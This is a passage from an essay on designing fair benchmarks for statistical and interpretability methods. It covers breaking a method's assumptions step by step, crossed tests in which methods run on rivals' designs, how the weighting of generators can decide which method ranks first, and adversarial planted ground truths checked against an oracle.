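2. Break the assumptions one at a time and by increasing degrees.
3. Run every method on every generator, including generators that suit its rivals.
4. Add a trivial baseline and an oracle baseline.
5. Hold back some generators until the method is finished.
6. Check whether the methods rank in the same order on natural cases.

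Developers don't always state what their methods assume, so other researchers may have to work it out, as Hindupur and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. They then used evidence from real models to choose which assumptions to break. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts seem to need only one. This made it worth testing an autoencoder that assumes every concept has the same number of dimensions.

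Violating an assumption gradually shows where a method stops working. Kugler and colleagues did this with two causal discovery algorithms. DirectLiNGAM infers the direction of arrows from the shape of the noise, which must not be Gaussian. FLOP uses only correlations, so it recovers an equivalence class of graphs, from which the researchers picked one at random. They simulated 50 variables and drew the noise from a family of distributions that is Gaussian when its shape parameter β is 2. DirectLiNGAM got worse as β approached 2 and failed close to it, while FLOP was unaffected. When they instead added more arrows to the graph, FLOP quickly got worse and DirectLiNGAM still did fairly well.

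A test at one setting could have been misleading about both algorithms. With β at 1.4, the noise satisfies DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, yet FLOP made fewer errors on fairly sparse random graphs. The equivalence classes of those graphs are small, so correlations determine the direction of nearly every arrow. On chains of 50 variables, where each class contains 50 graphs, DirectLiNGAM did better. Kugler and colleagues know of no theory that predicts how much data DirectLiNGAM needs at a given β, so for now users must rely on experiments like these.

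Changing one assumption at a time can miss violations that are damaging only in combination, so a benchmark also needs some generators that break several assumptions at once. A single change can also have side effects. In one case, standardising variables during a simulation also narrowed the range of strengths of the causal links.

### Testing methods on their rivals' designs

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) chose two tasks and, for each, two published papers that had introduced a new method. Using a crossed design, they repeated each paper's own test and then ran its method on the other paper's test for the same task.

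One task was to group cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data, with success judged mainly by whether the subtypes differed in survival. The other was to find, in simulated data, genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples.

| Method | Task | In its own paper's test | In the other paper's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | cancer subtypes | best, with significant survival differences in 25 of 34 datasets | among the three worst at finding survival differences |
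| NEMO | cancer subtypes | first or joint first on both measures that counted successful datasets | best, with significant survival differences in 16 of 34 datasets |
| SFMEB | gene activity | best in 13 of 15 settings | worse than every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg2 | gene activity | generally good, but failed in some settings where most genes differed | worse than every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

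Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's test. Nießl and colleagues also changed the data, the competitors and the scoring separately, and the data made the most difference, even with the cancer datasets, which were real and came from the same source. PINSPlus's developers had used all ten cancer types in NEMO's test and found significant differences in nine. Nießl and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how the two papers had prepared the data.

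They describe two kinds of overfitting that could explain such drops. Developers may, without any dishonesty, choose a test on which their method does well, or keep adjusting the method until it does well on the test they have. NEMO, the only method that held up, was also the only one whose developers had reused the design of their own earlier comparison study. This fits the overfitting explanation, but four methods are too few to establish it. The researchers also ran methods they had not developed, and experts in those methods might have chosen better settings.

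Success on data simulated with a rival's software is stronger evidence than success on one's own simulations, but it isn't conclusive. MBCdeg2's developers simulated their data with the software for TCC, a competing method with a correction designed for the kind of unbalanced data they used. MBCdeg2 generally beat TCC even in the settings where TCC did well, but it did badly on the data from SFMEB's paper.

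### Held-back generators and natural cases

Holding back generators guards against methods tuned too closely to the test. Bartoš and colleagues propose a related safeguard for statistics, in which developers test their methods on generators that other people have contributed to a shared benchmark. Whenever someone adds a generator, the existing methods run on it too. Developers can still tune their methods to public generators, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new ones.

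Their prototype uses four sets of simulations from earlier papers to test methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of studies with striking results to be published more often. The method p-uniform* improved on its predecessor in two sets but gave erratic results in the other two, apparently because some of the simulated collections contained few or no non-significant results. Someone who tested it on only the first two sets would have missed the problem. For most methods, a significant result was weak evidence that an effect was real. RoBMA was the exception. Bartoš had helped develop it, but other researchers had designed all the simulations.

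Comparing how methods rank on planted and natural cases requires natural cases with known answers, such as labelled frauds or rivers whose direction of flow is known. It also requires enough methods that the two rankings are unlikely to match by chance. Unrelated rankings of three methods match exactly one time in six, but with six methods they match only one time in 720.

Some tasks have no natural answers to test against. Bartoš and colleagues point out that researchers can check a prediction against what happened, but usually can't tell from one real dataset whether an estimate is biased. The best available substitute is then a wide range of generators.

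### Choosing the mix chooses the winner

A benchmark with several generators has to combine their results, and the weights it uses can decide how the methods rank. Bartoš and colleagues note that if a ranking averages over all simulated conditions, someone can shift it by contributing a set with many conditions. If it averages over sets, they can shift it by contributing more sets.

The two-sensor example makes the effect easy to calculate. Detector E flags extreme values and detector D flags disagreement between the sensors. Suppose a share λ of the anomalies comes from adding 6 to both values and the rest come from reversing the correlation. The shares of all anomalies that the detectors catch are

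E: 0.999λ + 0.004(1 − λ)

D: 0.003λ + 0.631(1 − λ).

The two detectors catch the same share of the anomalies, about 39%, when λ = 0.627/1.623, or about 0.39. A designer who prefers D can set λ to 0.2 and one who prefers E can set it to 0.5, and both mixes would look reasonable.

The table adds a third detector, M, which flags a reading if its squared Mahalanobis distance is above 11.6. This threshold gives false alarms on about 0.3% of normal readings.

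| Share of added-6 anomalies (λ) | Caught by E | Caught by D | Caught by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 51% | 67% |
| 0.39 | 39% | 39% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 13% | 91% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Worst case | 0.4% | 0.3% | 59% |

Plotting the catch rates against λ shows where the best detector changes. A user who knows roughly which anomalies to expect can read off which detector to use and see how much lower the catch rate would be if they guessed λ wrong. M catches the most anomalies at every λ from about 0.05 to 0.99.

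The worst-case score suits users who have no idea of λ's value. Each detector's catch rate changes linearly with λ, so its lowest value is always at one end of the range, and the designer doesn't have to choose a mix. The worst case shows that E and D each miss one kind of anomaly almost completely, while M has no such gap. It can't help users choose between E and D, because their worst-case scores, 0.4% and 0.3%, are just their false-alarm rates. It also gives a rare anomaly as much weight as a common one, so it would count against E even in a factory where every fault was a power surge.

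An oracle detector that knows both distributions and also raises false alarms on 0.3% of normal readings can catch only about 69% of the reversed-correlation anomalies. M's worst result, 59%, should therefore be compared with 69% rather than 100%.

### Adversarial ground truths

M's worst case covers only two plants, and someone who knew how M worked could design a third. Suppose both sensors freeze at exactly their average value, so every faulty reading is (0, 0). The Mahalanobis distance is then zero, the lowest possible, so M never flags the fault, and neither do E and D. An oracle designed for this fault would catch every case with practically no false alarms, because normal readings are almost never exactly zero on both sensors.

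An adversarial ground truth is a planted answer that a separate team chooses because it should be hard for the method. The team needs to know how the method works, and the method's developers should not see the plant before the test. The two teams also need to agree on an oracle and the minimum score it must reach. Otherwise, the planting team could draw its "anomalies" from the same distribution as the normal readings. Every detector would fail, but so would the oracle, and nobody would learn anything about the detectors.

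Some studies already use parts of this arrangement. Pawel and colleagues cite a genetics study in which one group simulated the data and another analysed them. Auditing games divide the work the same way, and AuditBench trains its models not to disclose what was planted, to make it hard to find. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that researchers with competing views could build a benchmark's first version together, so that no one group can skew it.

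Hostile plants may be as unrepresentative as friendly ones, even when they meet the oracle condition. Any detector with few false alarms leaves most normal readings unflagged, so an adversary can always pick one of those unflagged values and give it to every anomaly. A detector's failure rate on such plants therefore doesn't show how often it would fail in use.

A weaker oracle makes the test fairer. The regular-density oracle of Steinbuss and Böhm, which is based only on the distribution of normal data, would rate (0, 0) as the most normal reading, so by that standard the frozen sensors are an unfair test of a detector that receives no labels. But sensors do sometimes freeze, and an engineer would want to know that M can't detect this. The rules could therefore require the planting team to name a plausible cause for each plant, and the results could be reported separately from any average.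 A single plant can also refute a developer's claim that a method works whenever certain assumptions hold, however rare that plant is, if it is recoverable, satisfies the assumptions and makes the method fail.

Another objection is that some structures are impossible for any method to identify, such as the direction of a causal chain with Gaussian noise of unknown size. Suppose the true arrows in a chain of 50 variables all run from one end to the other. The chain's equivalence class contains 50 graphs. A graph picked at random from that class would have half of its arrows reversed on average, and no algorithm could do better without further information.

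The oracle condition rules out such plants if the oracle works from the same data as the method. The oracle may be given a description of how the generator works, but not the graph the generator used. Where nobody can build such an oracle, another method's success can be used instead. DirectLiNGAM's results on chains with non-Gaussian noise, for example, show that the data contained information about the arrows' directions. Supervised probes serve a similar purpose in tests of sparse autoencoders.

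Designers can also score only what the data can determine, which for the Gaussian chain is the equivalence class. They may even want to include some unidentifiable structures on purpose. A good method should report that several graphs fit the chain equally well, and users need to know if a method instead returns a single graph with high confidence.
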